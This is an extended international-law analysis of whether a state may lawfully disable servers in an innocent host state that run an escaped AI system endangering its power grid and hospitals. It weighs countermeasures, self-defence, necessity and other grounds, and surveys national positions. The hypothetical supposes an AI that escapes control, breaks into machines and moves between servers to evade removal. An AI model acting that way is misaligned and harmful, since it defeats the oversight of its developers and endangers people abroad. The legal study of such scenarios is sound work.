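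The tribunal in the air routes dispute remarked that each state establishes for itself its legal situation towards other states. A might cite this to argue that its own view of H's conduct is enough to justify countermeasures. The Commission rejects that reading because the tribunal found that France had broken the agreement, and so never decided whether an unjustified belief would have been enough.

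The mistake would make A the wrongdoer. H could demand compensation and, if A refused, take countermeasures of its own. By then each government might believe it was the injured party, which is one reason the rule places the risk on the state that acts.

Mistakes of this kind are likely. O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that attackers can hide behind networks of hijacked computers or imitate other users' addresses. An AI system that rents some machines and breaks into others could leave an equally confusing trail. Even if A traces the system to the right building, it still has to work out what H's government knew and could have done, and most of the evidence is in H.

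The Commission notes that a state runs the same risk with the other circumstances precluding wrongfulness. If A pleads necessity, it must be right about the danger and the lack of alternatives, but it need not be right about H's guilt, which is probably the hardest fact for it to establish from abroad.

### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". To rely on this right, A would have to show that an armed attack has occurred, that someone carried it out, and that the right extends to targets in H.

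In its Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The United States instead treats every use of force as an armed attack. Most lawyers accept that a cyber operation can qualify if its scale and effects resemble those of a serious conventional attack, but O'Meara finds no agreement on how to make the comparison. Operations that cause physical destruction or injury are the easiest cases. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, by 2021 only France had openly said that an operation causing neither could justify a forcible response, and no state had relied on self-defence against a cyber operation.

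A's case would therefore be weak if the AI system had only slowed A's hospital networks, but much stronger if it had burned out transformers in midwinter or if patients had died when their ventilators stopped. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) emphasises that the test of scale and effects disregards the intentions behind an operation, so A would not have to prove what the system was trying to do.

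The law is less clear on who can commit an armed attack. Before 2001, the prevailing view was that an armed attack had to come from a state's own forces, or from a group acting on a state's behalf or with its substantial involvement. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council, NATO and individual states treated self-defence as also covering attacks by non-state groups. The ICJ seemed uncomfortable with this extension in cases it decided in 2004 and 2005.

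Even on the wider view, the attacker is a group of people. O'Meara expects the defending state to attribute the attack to its author, whether a state or a non-state actor, and to direct force only at that author. Neither D nor the developer sent the system to attack A, so A would have to take the large step of arguing that the software itself counts as a non-state actor. Otherwise, the emergency looks more like an industrial accident with effects across a border, and even a very deadly accident does not trigger the right of self-defence.

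### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Even if A wins both of those arguments, its targets are in a state that attacked nobody, so it would need the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to reach them. On this view, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state actor may use force against that actor in a host state's territory, without the host's consent, if the host is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds versions of the argument in South Africa's defence of its operations in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's in northern Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on it after killing Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

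The doctrine would cover some blameless hosts. A host that knows about the system but lacks the specialists to remove it is unable to deal with the threat, though it has usually done nothing wrong. The doctrine fits the unaware host in the hypothetical case less well, because A can hardly call H's government unwilling or unable without having told it about the problem, unless the attack leaves no time for a message.

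Terranova thinks the doctrine would let strong states override the sovereignty of weak ones. Few governments will find it easy to stop an attack that uses AI, and the least-developed countries will find it hardest, so they would be the most exposed to foreign force. Terranova would prefer to remove "unable" from the doctrine and keep only "unwilling". This would protect nearly every blameless host, because an unwilling host is already at fault on any view that makes due diligence binding. But it would also leave A without a right of self-defence against a deadly attack from the territory of a state that was doing its best to stop it and failing.

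Terranova's concern for poor countries is sound, but richer countries should worry too. After the intrusion into Australia's health statistics portal, an impatient neighbouring state might have called even Australia "unable".

States still argue about the doctrine, and the International Law Commission did not settle the matter. Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers the relationship between a defending state and its attacker but leaves open how self-defence affects third states.

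The law of self-defence also has limits. Force must be a last resort, so A could not use it if repairing a weakness in the grid's software would reliably stop the attack. O'Meara would also confine the targets to military ones connected with the attack, and commercial servers that a company rented out in good faith do not easily fit that description. Even if A chose a quieter operation that did not amount to force, it would still need an armed attack before it could use self-defence to excuse the breach of H's sovereignty.

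### Force majeure and distress

Force majeure excuses a state that could not have done otherwise. A typical case is a military aircraft that a storm drives into foreign airspace. A's engineers would disable the servers by choice. Leaving H's territory alone might be disastrous for A, but it would be possible.

France pleaded force majeure in the Rainbow Warrior arbitration with New Zealand. It had removed two of its officers from the Pacific island of Hao, where an agreement between the two countries required them to stay. The tribunal briefly dismissed the plea because force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, not just greater difficulty or burden in performing an obligation.

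France had more success with distress, which allows for some choice and does not require any wrong by the other state. The tribunal accepted the plea for one officer, whose medical condition was a real danger. It rejected the plea for the other, who was pregnant and wanted to see her dying father, because her life was never at risk and excellent medical facilities were nearby.

Distress, under Article 24, protects only the person who acts and people in their care, and A's cyber unit has no one in its care. The Commission requires a special relationship between the rescuer and the people in danger, and leaves more general emergencies to necessity. Technical staff at a public hospital in A would have a stronger case if they cut off a machine in H because it was shutting down the ventilators on their wards. They could do only what was needed to save those patients, and they could not plead distress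 if their action was likely to create a comparable danger in one of H's own hospitals. Distress might therefore excuse an emergency act against one machine, but it would not cover a planned operation to protect the national grid.

### Security Council authorisation

The UN Security Council could give A all the legal authority it needs. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can respond to a threat to the peace by imposing binding measures and authorising armed force, without finding that any state has committed a wrong. H would have to accept the decision even though it was blameless, because UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

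The difficulty is getting the votes. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were involved in the incidents of 2026, are American companies, so in a real case D could well be a state with a veto. D might not want the Council to discuss how the system escaped. It could still vote, because the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to Chapter VII decisions. Other permanent members might hesitate to set a precedent for foreign operations inside data centres on their own territory.

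The Security Council can move quickly when its permanent members agree. It adopted a resolution on the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day, although that resolution did not authorise a particular operation. A would need a decision that named H, or at least described the machines and what A could do to them. O'Meara considers recourse to the Council perhaps unrealistic for specific cyberattacks, because these are fast and unpredictable. Recourse is more plausible if the system occupies H's servers for weeks than if the grid is about to fail.

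### Retorsion

Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful conduct. After Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, the Obama administration expelled Russian diplomats and imposed economic sanctions. In 2020 the European Union imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three organisations over several cyber operations. If no treaty between them forbids it, A could take similar measures against H, such as withdrawing voluntary aid or recalling its ambassador. A would not have to prove any fault.

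None of this would disable a server. If H does not know about the AI system, punishing H would be pointless until A had explained the problem, and a request might then be enough. If H is trying to remove the system and failing, sanctions could make H less able to succeed. A can also block traffic from H's data centres at its own border. This is lawful in most circumstances and might protect the grid for a time, but the system would keep running and could move.

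Under the British view of sovereignty, however, wiping commercial servers probably breaches no obligation to H and would itself count as retorsion.

### Comparing the grounds

The table compares the grounds on the assumption that disabling the servers breaches an obligation to H. It leaves out consent, which would make the other grounds unnecessary.

| Ground | Does it need a prior wrong? | Does it reach a blameless host? | Can A use it within hours? |
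|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Yes, by the state they target | No | Sometimes, after calling on that state to comply |
| Self-defence | It needs an armed attack | Only under the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine | Yes |
| Force majeure | No | Yes, but only for acts A could not avoid | No, because A has a choice |
| Distress | No | Yes, to save the actor's own life or people in the actor's care | Yes |
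| Security Council authorisation | No, a threat to the peace is enough | Yes | Rarely, and one veto can block it |
| Retorsion | No | Yes, but it cannot include disabling the servers | Yes, though pressure takes time to work |
| Necessity | No | Yes | Yes, if A meets every condition |

### How much the process of elimination proves

These results make necessity the ground A is most likely to plead if it acts without H's consent. Arimatsu and Schmitt reach a similar conclusion about a similar case, in which a non-state actor attacks one state from the territory of another that is not responsible for the attack and cannot stop it. Countermeasures are unavailable, but the victim state may be able to rely on necessity if the danger to an essential interest is grave enough and the other conditions are met. Their attacker is presumably human, but that matters less for necessity than for self-defence,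 because A can plead necessity without identifying an attacker.

Ruling out the other legal grounds does not show that a plea of necessity would succeed, because international law does not guarantee a state a legal ground for acting in every emergency. If A also fails to satisfy Article 25, disabling the servers is a wrongful act for which A is responsible, even if most governments would have done the same.

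If H learns of the system and refuses to act, A can consider countermeasures, on any view that makes due diligence binding. A would have good reason to prefer them, because the conditions of Article 25 would not apply. But countermeasures would be justified only if H was at fault. A careful government that was unsure of the facts would therefore plead necessity in the alternative, so that it would not be left without a defence if it was wrong about what H knew.

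An AI attack that killed many people would also make self-defence a serious argument. A government would probably invoke it, because self-defence can justify force and, like countermeasures, does not require a threat to an essential interest. The government would still have to explain how a system that nobody directs can commit an armed attack, and why an innocent state should bear the response. Article 51 would require A to report its action immediately to the Security Council, where H could contest both points.

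## Why does necessity need no prior wrongful act?

Consent requires the other state to have agreed to the act, self-defence requires it to have launched an armed attack, and countermeasures require it to have broken an obligation. Necessity doesn't depend on the other state's conduct. The International Law Commission says in its commentary to Article 25 that the plea arises from an "irreconcilable conflict" between one of a state's obligations and one of its essential interests. In the hypothetical case, A owes H a duty to leave its territory alone, but may be unable to protect its own grid and hospitals without breaching that duty. This conflict would exist whether H had helped the AI system, ignored it or been unaware of it.

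### Roberto Ago's proposal

The modern form of this argument comes from Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility, the member who prepares drafts for the others to debate. Ago proposed an article on necessity in an addendum to his eighth report. The Commission adopted a version of it in 1980 as draft Article 33, the forerunner of Article 25, and the United Nations published the draft with a long commentary.

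According to that commentary, necessity does not depend on whether the state acted against consented, committed a wrongful act or engaged in aggression. The Commission contrasted necessity most sharply with self-defence. In both, a state responds to a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, but self-defence also requires that the state acted against caused the danger by using force. A plea of necessity can succeed even if that state had no part in the danger.

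Like necessity, force majeure and distress do not depend on the other state's conduct, but they cover people who have no real choice, whereas a state that pleads necessity has one. The Commission wrote that such a state must have known it was breaching an obligation and decided to do so anyway. State A could hardly deny this, since its engineers would have planned the operation and its ministers would have approved it. The danger must also threaten the state itself, not just the officials who act for it. The Commission's examples included dangers to a state's economic survival, its internal peace and the conditions in which its essential services can function. A failing power grid fits the last of these well.

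Many nineteenth-century writers described necessity as a clash between two rights, in which a state's right of self-preservation outranked the rights of its neighbours. On that view, A's emergency would give it a right to the servers. By 1980 most writers had given up this idea, because the holder of a right can demand something from someone else, and a state in an emergency makes no such demand. They preferred to describe necessity as a conflict between one state's essential interest and another state's right. The Commission mentioned both theories, and another about conflicting legal norms, but did not choose between them because the rule would be the same under each. If the conflict is between an interest and a right, H still has its right to control its territory while A is overriding it.

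### Blameless parties in the earlier cases

In several of the cases the Commission relied on, the party that bore the loss had done nothing wrong. In the 1930s Greece owed money to a Belgian company under two arbitral awards and was slow to pay. Greece's counsel told the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's ICJ, that a government may have too little money to satisfy both its creditors and its people, and that essential public services come first. Belgium's counsel agreed with the principle, but only as a reason to suspend payment, not to cancel the debt. The Court did not decide whether Greece's finances were bad enough, but the Commission read the judgment as accepting the principle.

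The United Nations text of 1980 also describes how Greece settled refugees from Turkey on land belonging to people who had taken Bulgarian nationality and left. The owners had a treaty right to return. A League of Nations commission concluded that Greece could not evict the refugees and proposed that it compensate the owners. In another case, a French company had simply relied on mining and transport concessions granted by Venezuela. Venezuela cancelled them because Colombia claimed the same land and war was becoming likely, and a claims commission accepted its argument.

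In a more recent precedent, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, just outside British territorial waters, carrying 119,000 tons of crude oil. Britain tried to disperse the oil with detergents, and a salvage firm tried to refloat the tanker. When the ship broke apart, the government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, and no government protested. The Commission thought that necessity would have made the bombing lawful even if the shipowner had objected.

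None of these events took place on the territory of another state that objected. The Commission considered that possibility in 1980, using an example that resembles the hypothetical case. A fire spreads through a forest on both sides of a border. The neighbouring state did not start the fire and has not refused to help, but it has neither the time nor the means to put out the part on its own side. The Commission was willing to treat crossing the border to fight the fire as necessity.

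A could cite this example, but the Commission made it up, so it is not evidence of what states do, and the 2001 commentary to Article 25 does not repeat it. The example also assumes that the neighbour cannot act in time. An unaware H may have police and technicians who could disconnect the machines as soon as someone told them where to look.

An older incident did take place on another state's territory, when British forces entered the United States in 1837 and destroyed the *Caroline*, a private vessel carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. The Commission considers it a case of necessity, although lawyers often cite it as a precedent for self-defence. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, insisted that Britain show a "clear and absolute necessity" for hostile acts in the territory of a country with which it was at peace. The two governments later agreed that such a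 necessity could arise, and Britain's envoy accepted that it would suspend the duty to respect foreign territory only briefly and within narrow limits. But the incident long predates the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, so it is a poor guide to what A's forces could do in H today.

### What takes the place of fault?

The wrong that provokes a countermeasure determines whom the responding state may target, how much harm it may do and when it must stop. A blameless host has committed no wrong that could set these limits, so for necessity the Commission derived them from the danger and from the interests of the state harmed by the response.

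| | Countermeasure | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Why this state? | It breached an obligation to A | A cannot avert the danger without breaching an obligation to it |
| How serious must the situation be? | Any breach that injures A may be enough | A grave and imminent peril must threaten an essential interest |
| Does another lawful way of solving the problem rule it out? | Not by itself, though A must first call for compliance | Yes, even if it is slower to arrange or costs more |
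| How much harm may A do? | Harm commensurate with A's injury | Only what is strictly necessary, and no serious impairment of an essential interest |
| When must A stop? | When the responsible state has complied | When the peril ends |

Suppose the AI system in H is copying trade secrets from companies in A but is not disrupting the grid or hospitals. If H knew and did nothing, A might be able to take countermeasures, assuming that due diligence is a binding obligation on states. If H is blameless, A has to tolerate the theft or ask for help, because losing some trade secrets is unlikely to threaten an essential interest, as necessity requires. A must tolerate considerable harm before it may override the rights of a state that has done it no wrong.

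The requirement that A have no other way is also much stricter than anything in the law of countermeasures, which lets a wronged state apply pressure instead of waiting. To plead necessity, A must first rule out cooperation with H, the state whose rights it wants to override. H's willingness to help can therefore defeat the plea, even though H's guilt or innocence is irrelevant.

The comparison of interests does not depend on guilt either. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea as covering the breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". This wording is useful because it distinguishes the states by the danger each faces rather than by blame.

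In the International Law Commission's *1620th meeting* (1980), one member doubted that this balance should be the same when the state acted against had caused the whole emergency. The member noted that the draft did not deal with such a case and questioned whether proportionality would then fully apply. Article 25 contains no separate rule for it, but the suggestion shows how fault might loosen the limits on the plea, all of which a blameless host can insist on.

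These conditions explain when A may act, but not fully why H should bear the harm. The Commission answers that the obligation A breaches is less weighty or urgent than the interest A protects, and that A must comply again once the danger has passed. This answer is persuasive if A's hospitals recover after it stops a rented machine for an afternoon, but less so if a customer in H also loses the only copy of a database stored on that machine's disk.

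### Is necessity a justification or an excuse?

Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrongful but relieves the person or state that did it of responsibility. In *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* (2017), Vidmar borrows Vaughan Lowe's example of someone who breaks the speed limit while driving to hospital in an emergency. The law could allow emergency drivers to speed, which would be a justification, or keep the speed limit for everyone and decline to prosecute the driver, which would be an excuse.

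Vidmar argues that necessity is an excuse. An exception written into a speed limit invites more drivers to decide that they qualify, whereas an excuse leaves the limit intact and makes each driver explain the circumstances afterwards. On this view, A would always breach H's sovereignty by disabling the servers, and could only ask other states or a court to excuse the breach after the fact. Vidmar also points out that the Commission's own commentary describes necessity as rarely available "to excuse" non-performance of an obligation.

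That wording is fairly weak evidence. Vidmar acknowledges that the Articles do not distinguish systematically between the two kinds of defence, and the International Law Commission has long used the word "excuse" loosely. According to one Commission record from the second reading of the Articles, Ago's list of circumstances derived from a list of "excuses" that an earlier rapporteur, Gerald Fitzmaurice, had drawn up for the law of treaties. The record describes Fitzmaurice's work as an unacknowledged source.

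The Commission's other language supports the view that necessity is a justification, which makes an act lawful, rather than an excuse. Article 25 belongs to a chapter on circumstances "precluding wrongfulness", and an act that is not wrongful needs no excuse. In its 1980 commentary, the Commission wrote that the bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* would have been "internationally lawful", and that necessity could preclude the wrongfulness of Greece's settling refugees on other people's land. The comparison of interests also supports this view, because if A protects something much more important than what it damages, it has arguably done what the law should encourage. A driver who speeds on an empty road to save a dying passenger seems to have a justification too, although Vidmar treats the choice of a lesser evil as typical of an excuse.

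A duty to compensate is compatible with treating necessity as either a justification or an excuse. People do not usually pay for lawful conduct, which suggests an excuse, but the Commission accepted in the Greek refugee case that the government could be cleared of wrongfulness and still owe the landowners money.

Lahmann relies on Federica Paddeu's book on these concepts, *Justification and Excuse in International Law* (2018), for the history of the plea. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that experts are still divided, but take no position themselves. States once regarded necessity as a right closely connected with self-preservation, while some lawyers now think it only suspends responsibility for a time. On the texts alone, justification is the more natural reading, because the Commission repeatedly wrote that necessity removes wrongfulness. Vidmar's better argument is the policy one, about what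 happens to a rule when states can lawfully depart from it on their own assessment.

### Why the answer matters more to an innocent host

If the state acted against responds with countermeasures, whether necessity is a justification or an excuse may decide which state is in the right.

Suppose A satisfies every condition of Article 25 and wipes the servers, and H then freezes A's bank accounts. If necessity is a justification, A has committed no wrong and H has nothing to take countermeasures against. H would become the wrongdoer, although it had done nothing wrong before A's engineers entered its networks. If necessity is an excuse, A's act is still wrongful and H has at least an argument for responding. A would reply that countermeasures are available only against a responsible state, and that the excuse has relieved it of responsibility. The Articles do not clearly resolve this.

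Whether necessity is a justification or an excuse matters less if H was at fault. A could then defend the operation as a countermeasure, assuming it met the conditions, and H could hardly complain that the law had ignored its innocence. The distinction matters more to a blameless host. A justification would mean that, legally, nobody wronged H, whereas an excuse would preserve the finding that A violated H's rights. That finding could matter to H's government when it explains to its citizens why a foreign state has been inside their data centres.

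Whether necessity is a justification or an excuse could also affect A's allies. If A's act is justified, a state that helps A is helping with something lawful. But an excuse may belong to A alone, so an ally whose own hospitals were safe might need a separate legal ground. Lahmann returns to the debate about the nature of necessity for this reason.

Vidmar argues that the "unwilling or unable" doctrine in effect attributes an attack to the host because the host did not prevent it. For a host that tries to help but is unable to stop the attack, this amounts to strict liability, meaning responsibility without fault. Necessity lets the victim state act without pretending that the host is responsible. Vidmar's essay is about armed force, and the Commission says that Article 25 was not meant to settle such questions, which it leaves to the rules on force. But the point about blame applies just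 as well to a quiet operation against a server. A government under pressure would not need to accuse H of complicity to have a legal case.

Members of the International Law Commission recognized that necessity could burden a state that had done nothing wrong. In records published with the Commission's *1618th Meeting* (1980), one member called it indispensable that the "innocent State" receive an indemnity, and proposed a paragraph clarifying that the duty to make good the damage remains. The Commission adopted a more cautious provision in a separate article, now Article 27, which leaves the question of compensation open. In its commentary, the Commission warns that without some possibility of compensation, a state could shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent third state.

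### Is the plea part of customary law?

Article 25 binds states only as far as it reflects custom, so a state can rely on it only if customary law recognises necessity. Critics have long argued that too few states have relied on the plea, or accepted it as law, to create a customary rule. According to Lahmann, several scholars objected to the Commission's draft on this ground, and also thought that such an exceptional defence did not fit the structure of international law and would favour powerful states. Britain warned in 1998 that the plea was open to very serious abuse. Scholars have continued to express reservations, and Lahmann considers Robert Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity in the Law of State Responsibility* (2012) the most succinct statement of them.

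Some arbitrators also had doubts. The Rainbow Warrior tribunal wrote that the Commission's draft article "allegedly" authorised unlawful action in a state of necessity, and called the proposal controversial. In a dispute between a Libyan investment company and Burundi, another tribunal declined to comment on whether the Commission should codify the doctrine, noting only that Burundi's measures did not appear to have been the sole means of protecting an essential interest.

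The critics can also argue that the precedents are weak. The cases about Greece's debts and Venezuela's concessions were largely disputes about money and property. Britain never mentioned necessity as a legal ground for bombing the *Torrey Canyon*, and other governments may have stayed silent only because they were glad the oil was burned. Russia's 1893 restrictions on seal hunting applied on the high seas, where no state was sovereign. Canada seized a Spanish fishing vessel in 1995 and defended the arrest as necessary to stop overfishing, but the ICJ held that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether necessity justified the arrest.

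The main reply is the ICJ's 1997 judgment in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, which accepted necessity as part of customary law, but only on an exceptional basis. Hungary's plea failed on the facts, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of.

Hungary and Slovakia had both treated the Commission's draft as an appropriate statement of the law, so the Court did not have to resolve a dispute over whether the plea existed. In the key passage, it relied on the Commission's views and did not survey state practice. The Commission then cited the judgment in its 2001 commentary as support for Article 25. A sceptic could fairly say that the holding is weaker evidence because the two bodies relied on each other.

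Still, Slovakia's acceptance of the Commission's framework carries some weight, because it would have gained from arguing that international law contains no such plea. Other courts have followed. Lahmann cites the *M/V Saiga* case of 1999, between Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Guinea, as another decision that referred to the defence before the Commission had finished its work. Governments had also given the draft some early support. According to a United Nations record of the debate in 1980, the American delegate agreed with including necessity for the reasons in the commentary, but thought the article's unusual negative wording was an attempt at presentational effect. More recently, several governments have accepted that the plea can apply to cyber emergencies.

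It is therefore hard to deny today that the plea exists, even if the evidence for it was thinner than the Commission suggested. Its use against a blameless state's territory is less well established. The Commission's leading examples include no judgment upholding a plea of necessity for a physical operation inside another state without that state's consent. A could correctly answer that the text of Article 25 covers obligations of every kind and makes no exception for territorial sovereignty. H's lawyers would be unlikely to persuade a court that necessity does not exist, but they would have a better chance of showing that A had not met the conditions.

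## Do states accept necessity as a ground for acting on servers abroad?

Norway has come closest to endorsing what A wants to do. In a 2021 contribution to a UN compendium, which the CCDCOE reproduces, it considered an internationally wrongful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country. Norway said the injured state may, under certain conditions, launch its own operation to destroy or disrupt the hostile one, "even if this violates the territorial sovereignty of the third State". Lahmann points out that Norway also said the injured state need not attribute the hostile operation to a particular state.

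Like H, the third country in this example is neither the attacker nor the victim. But H's lawyers could read the text more narrowly. The words "internationally wrongful" suggest that Norway may have had in mind a hostile state whose identity is uncertain, rather than a system that acts for nobody. Norway also wrote of destroying the hostile operation, not the machines it runs on. It did not say whether the injured state must contact the third country first.

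A has a good answer to the first point, because Norway stated a general rule before giving the example, and that rule covers any grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not". A flood, an epidemic or a runaway AI system could meet that description without anyone having committed a wrong. Norway's position therefore probably covers the hypothetical case, but only by inference from the general rule.

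### The other seven governments

Germany's 2021 position would help A too. It accepts that a state may sometimes take active counter-operations against malicious cyber operations when it cannot meet the conditions for countermeasures or self-defence. The state may act before it has established where the operation came from, but it should keep trying to find out who is responsible so that it can substantiate its grounds for acting. Germany always counts the protection of citizens against serious physical harm as an essential interest, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. A could therefore rely on the danger to its patients even if someone disputed that its hospital networks were critical infrastructure. Germany also warns governments not to assume too readily that an essential interest is at stake.

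The Netherlands said in 2019 that, to invoke necessity, a state need not determine the precise origin of the damage or whether another state is responsible for it. In the Dutch view, the plea exists mainly to let a state protect its own interests and limit the damage it suffers. The damage must be more than an impediment or inconvenience, but it need not be physical. The Dutch examples are the loss of virtually the whole internet and severe shocks to the financial markets.

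Neither Germany nor the Netherlands mentions servers in an uninvolved state, but their positions imply that a state can invoke necessity to act on them. This is because a state allowed to act before it knows who is responsible will sometimes act against a host that turns out to be innocent.

The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024), the most recent of the eight statements, allows a state to take countermeasures only if it can attribute the wrongful act to the state it targets. A state that takes them may itself commit a wrong if its assessment is incorrect. The paragraph on necessity does not require attribution. It requires evidence of the peril, judged by what was reasonably available at the time, and the action must not seriously impair another state's essential interests.

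France wrote in 2019 that it "does not rule out" invoking distress or necessity against a cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack. Its measures would have to remain peaceful and could not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned. Japan accepted in 2021, in a single sentence, that a state may invoke necessity when it meets the requirements of Article 25. Switzerland accepted in the same year that the narrow exceptions in the law of state responsibility may apply to cyber operations. Sweden agreed in 2022, but repeated the International Law Commission's warning that necessity will only rarely be available.

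The table compares the eight statements. The last column bears on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse.

| State | Must the acting state know who is responsible? | Does the statement mention a third state's infrastructure? | How does it describe the effect of the plea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (2021) | No | Yes | A breach in principle, but no responsibility |
| Germany (2021) | No, but it should keep investigating | No | Wrongfulness is precluded |
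| Netherlands (2019) | No | No | A justification |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Not addressed | No | The state acts in conformity with international law |
| France (2019) | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
| Japan (2021) | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
| Switzerland (2021) | Not addressed | No | Wrongfulness is precluded |
| Sweden (2022) | Not addressed | No | The state "is allowed" to act, but the plea may "excuse" it |

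The Czech and Dutch wording favours treating necessity as a justification, while Norway's sounds more like an excuse. Sweden used the language of both within three sentences, which suggests that governments did not choose these words with the scholarly debate in mind.

All eight governments also wrote from the position of a possible victim. None said it would accept a foreign operation on servers in its own territory on the same terms. But Norway's reasoning would apply to a data centre in Oslo if an AI system occupied it and threatened another country's power grid.

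### Governments that are not on the list

Seven of the eight states are European. The list does not include the United States, China, or any state in Africa or Latin America. Britain, an early critic of the plea, is also absent.

Costa Rica, Denmark and Ireland published general positions on cyber operations in 2023, Austria in 2024 and Colombia in 2025, according to the legal scholar Delerue. The CCDCOE's entries on necessity include none of these governments, nor the African Union's common position of 2024 or any other statement by a regional body. But the CCDCOE does not present its entries as a complete list, so a government's absence does not prove that it rejects the plea, or even that it has never mentioned it.

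The word "necessity" in a government document can also mislead. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* describes a position paper that refers to the "necessity of countermeasures". The position paper defends action against a state that has committed a wrong, so the phrase does not help A justify action against a blameless host.

The African Union takes a strict view of unauthorised access. Even if it has said nothing about the plea of necessity, a host that shares this view would object as soon as A's engineers logged in. China's position is similar. A would then need a ground such as necessity just to enter the servers, and these governments have not publicly accepted the plea for this purpose.

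### Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0

Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, on necessity, allows a state to respond to acts that put an essential interest in grave and imminent peril if its response is the sole means of protecting that interest. *Plea of Necessity* (Spáčil, 2022) lists the manual's experts' examples of operations that could meet this standard: shutting down a large electrical grid, grounding flights nationwide and altering health records in a way that endangers the population. The experts also accepted that necessity can justify measures against a state that bears no responsibility for the danger.

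Schaller's *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* criticises Rule 26, which is worded as a permission, whereas Article 25 is worded negatively. The rule's text also omits two of Article 25's conditions: A must not seriously impair H's essential interests, and A must not have contributed to the danger. Both conditions appear in the experts' commentary, so Schaller finds no substantial difference between the two versions. But a minister who read only the one-sentence rule during an emergency would miss H's main protection.

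Schaller makes a more serious criticism of the experts' claim to have restated existing law. He accepts that the plea itself is part of customary law but doubts whether custom requires a state to respect other states' essential interests. In 1832, for example, Portugal took British subjects' property to supply its troops during internal unrest. Britain's legal advisers thought a treaty protecting that property did not prevent Portugal from doing what was indispensable to its safety. Nobody weighed Portugal's interests against Britain's, and Schaller finds no such weighing in the *Caroline* incident or the Greek debt case either.

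If Schaller is right, the older cases give weak support to H's strongest protection, the limit on harm to other states' essential interests. National positions have strengthened the evidence since Schaller wrote in 2017. France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic all included the limit, and Japan accepted it by referring to Article 25. A could hardly cite these governments in support of the plea while ignoring the limit they attached to it.

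Schaller also objects to how the experts define an imminent peril. They treat a peril as imminent when the last chance to act against it is about to pass, even if the harm is still some way off. Schaller doubts that this reflects customary law and thinks it makes the plea easy to abuse, since a government can often claim that it would lose its last chance by waiting. A victim that finds unfamiliar code in its network may not be able to tell whether it is a tool for spying or the first step in a devastating attack.

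### Has any government acted on the plea?

In 2017, Schaller knew of no state practice showing how governments invoke necessity in response to cyber incidents. In 2022, Spáčil wrote that no state had yet invoked necessity to justify conduct in cyberspace. States have nevertheless carried out operations that affected servers abroad.

In 2016 US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, attacked the Islamic State group's online media by breaking into accounts and disrupting the group's use of its digital content. Yamaguchi (山口, 2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a commentary for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, notes that the group's files were on the same servers as civilians' data. To get approval, the planners had to show that they would target only the group's files.

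American officials reportedly disagreed about whether to notify the governments of the countries where the servers stood, which is less than asking for their consent. Notice could alert the target if it leaked, while keeping quiet could damage relations with a friendly state that later found out. A would face the same choice with H, though an AI system might detect a warning in different ways from a human group.

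This operation is the known example closest to A's plan, because the host states had no evident part in the group's activities. But the United States did not plead necessity. It was already fighting the group in Iraq and Syria and could have relied on self-defence. The operation also targeted particular accounts and files, so it is a poor precedent for wiping whole machines.

Cyber Command reportedly took the Internet Research Agency offline around the 2018 American midterm elections. The agency, a Russian organisation that spread disinformation, had reportedly interfered in the 2016 presidential election. The operation is less relevant to a blameless host, since its target was itself accused of interference.

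The FBI's action against KV Botnet avoided the problem of host states by targeting only routers in the United States. The botnet was a network of hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with suspected links to the Chinese government, used them to make its traffic look as if it came from inside the United States. The FBI used the botnet's own commands to gather the addresses of infected routers, selected those in the United States, and sent them a command to delete the malware.

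According to Yamaguchi, the FBI first tested its commands on the affected Cisco and Netgear models to make sure they would not harm other files. It also blocked the routers from communicating with the hackers, but an owner could undo this by restarting the device. The FBI sought a court warrant and arranged for internet providers to notify their customers. Since it removed nothing from routers abroad, it had no foreign government to ask for consent and no need to plead necessity for the removal. (If its search for infected routers sent commands to devices in other countries, a state that objects to all unauthorised access might still have complained.)

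The FBI's restraint could equally reflect an American view that cleaning foreign routers would be unlawful or the limits of an American warrant. Yamaguchi also mentions that police forces in several countries have shut down botnets together. These operations need no plea of necessity if each force acts on machines in its own territory or with the host's agreement. Such cooperation also makes it harder for A to argue that acting alone was its only option.

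### Japan's new powers

Japan has gone beyond its one-sentence position and given its police and armed forces the power to disable attacking servers. An expert panel advising the government had recommended these powers in November 2024 in *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言*, a set of proposals on cyber security. The panel thought that some operations on foreign servers would breach no rule, and that Japan could rely on countermeasures or necessity where an operation might violate another state's sovereignty.

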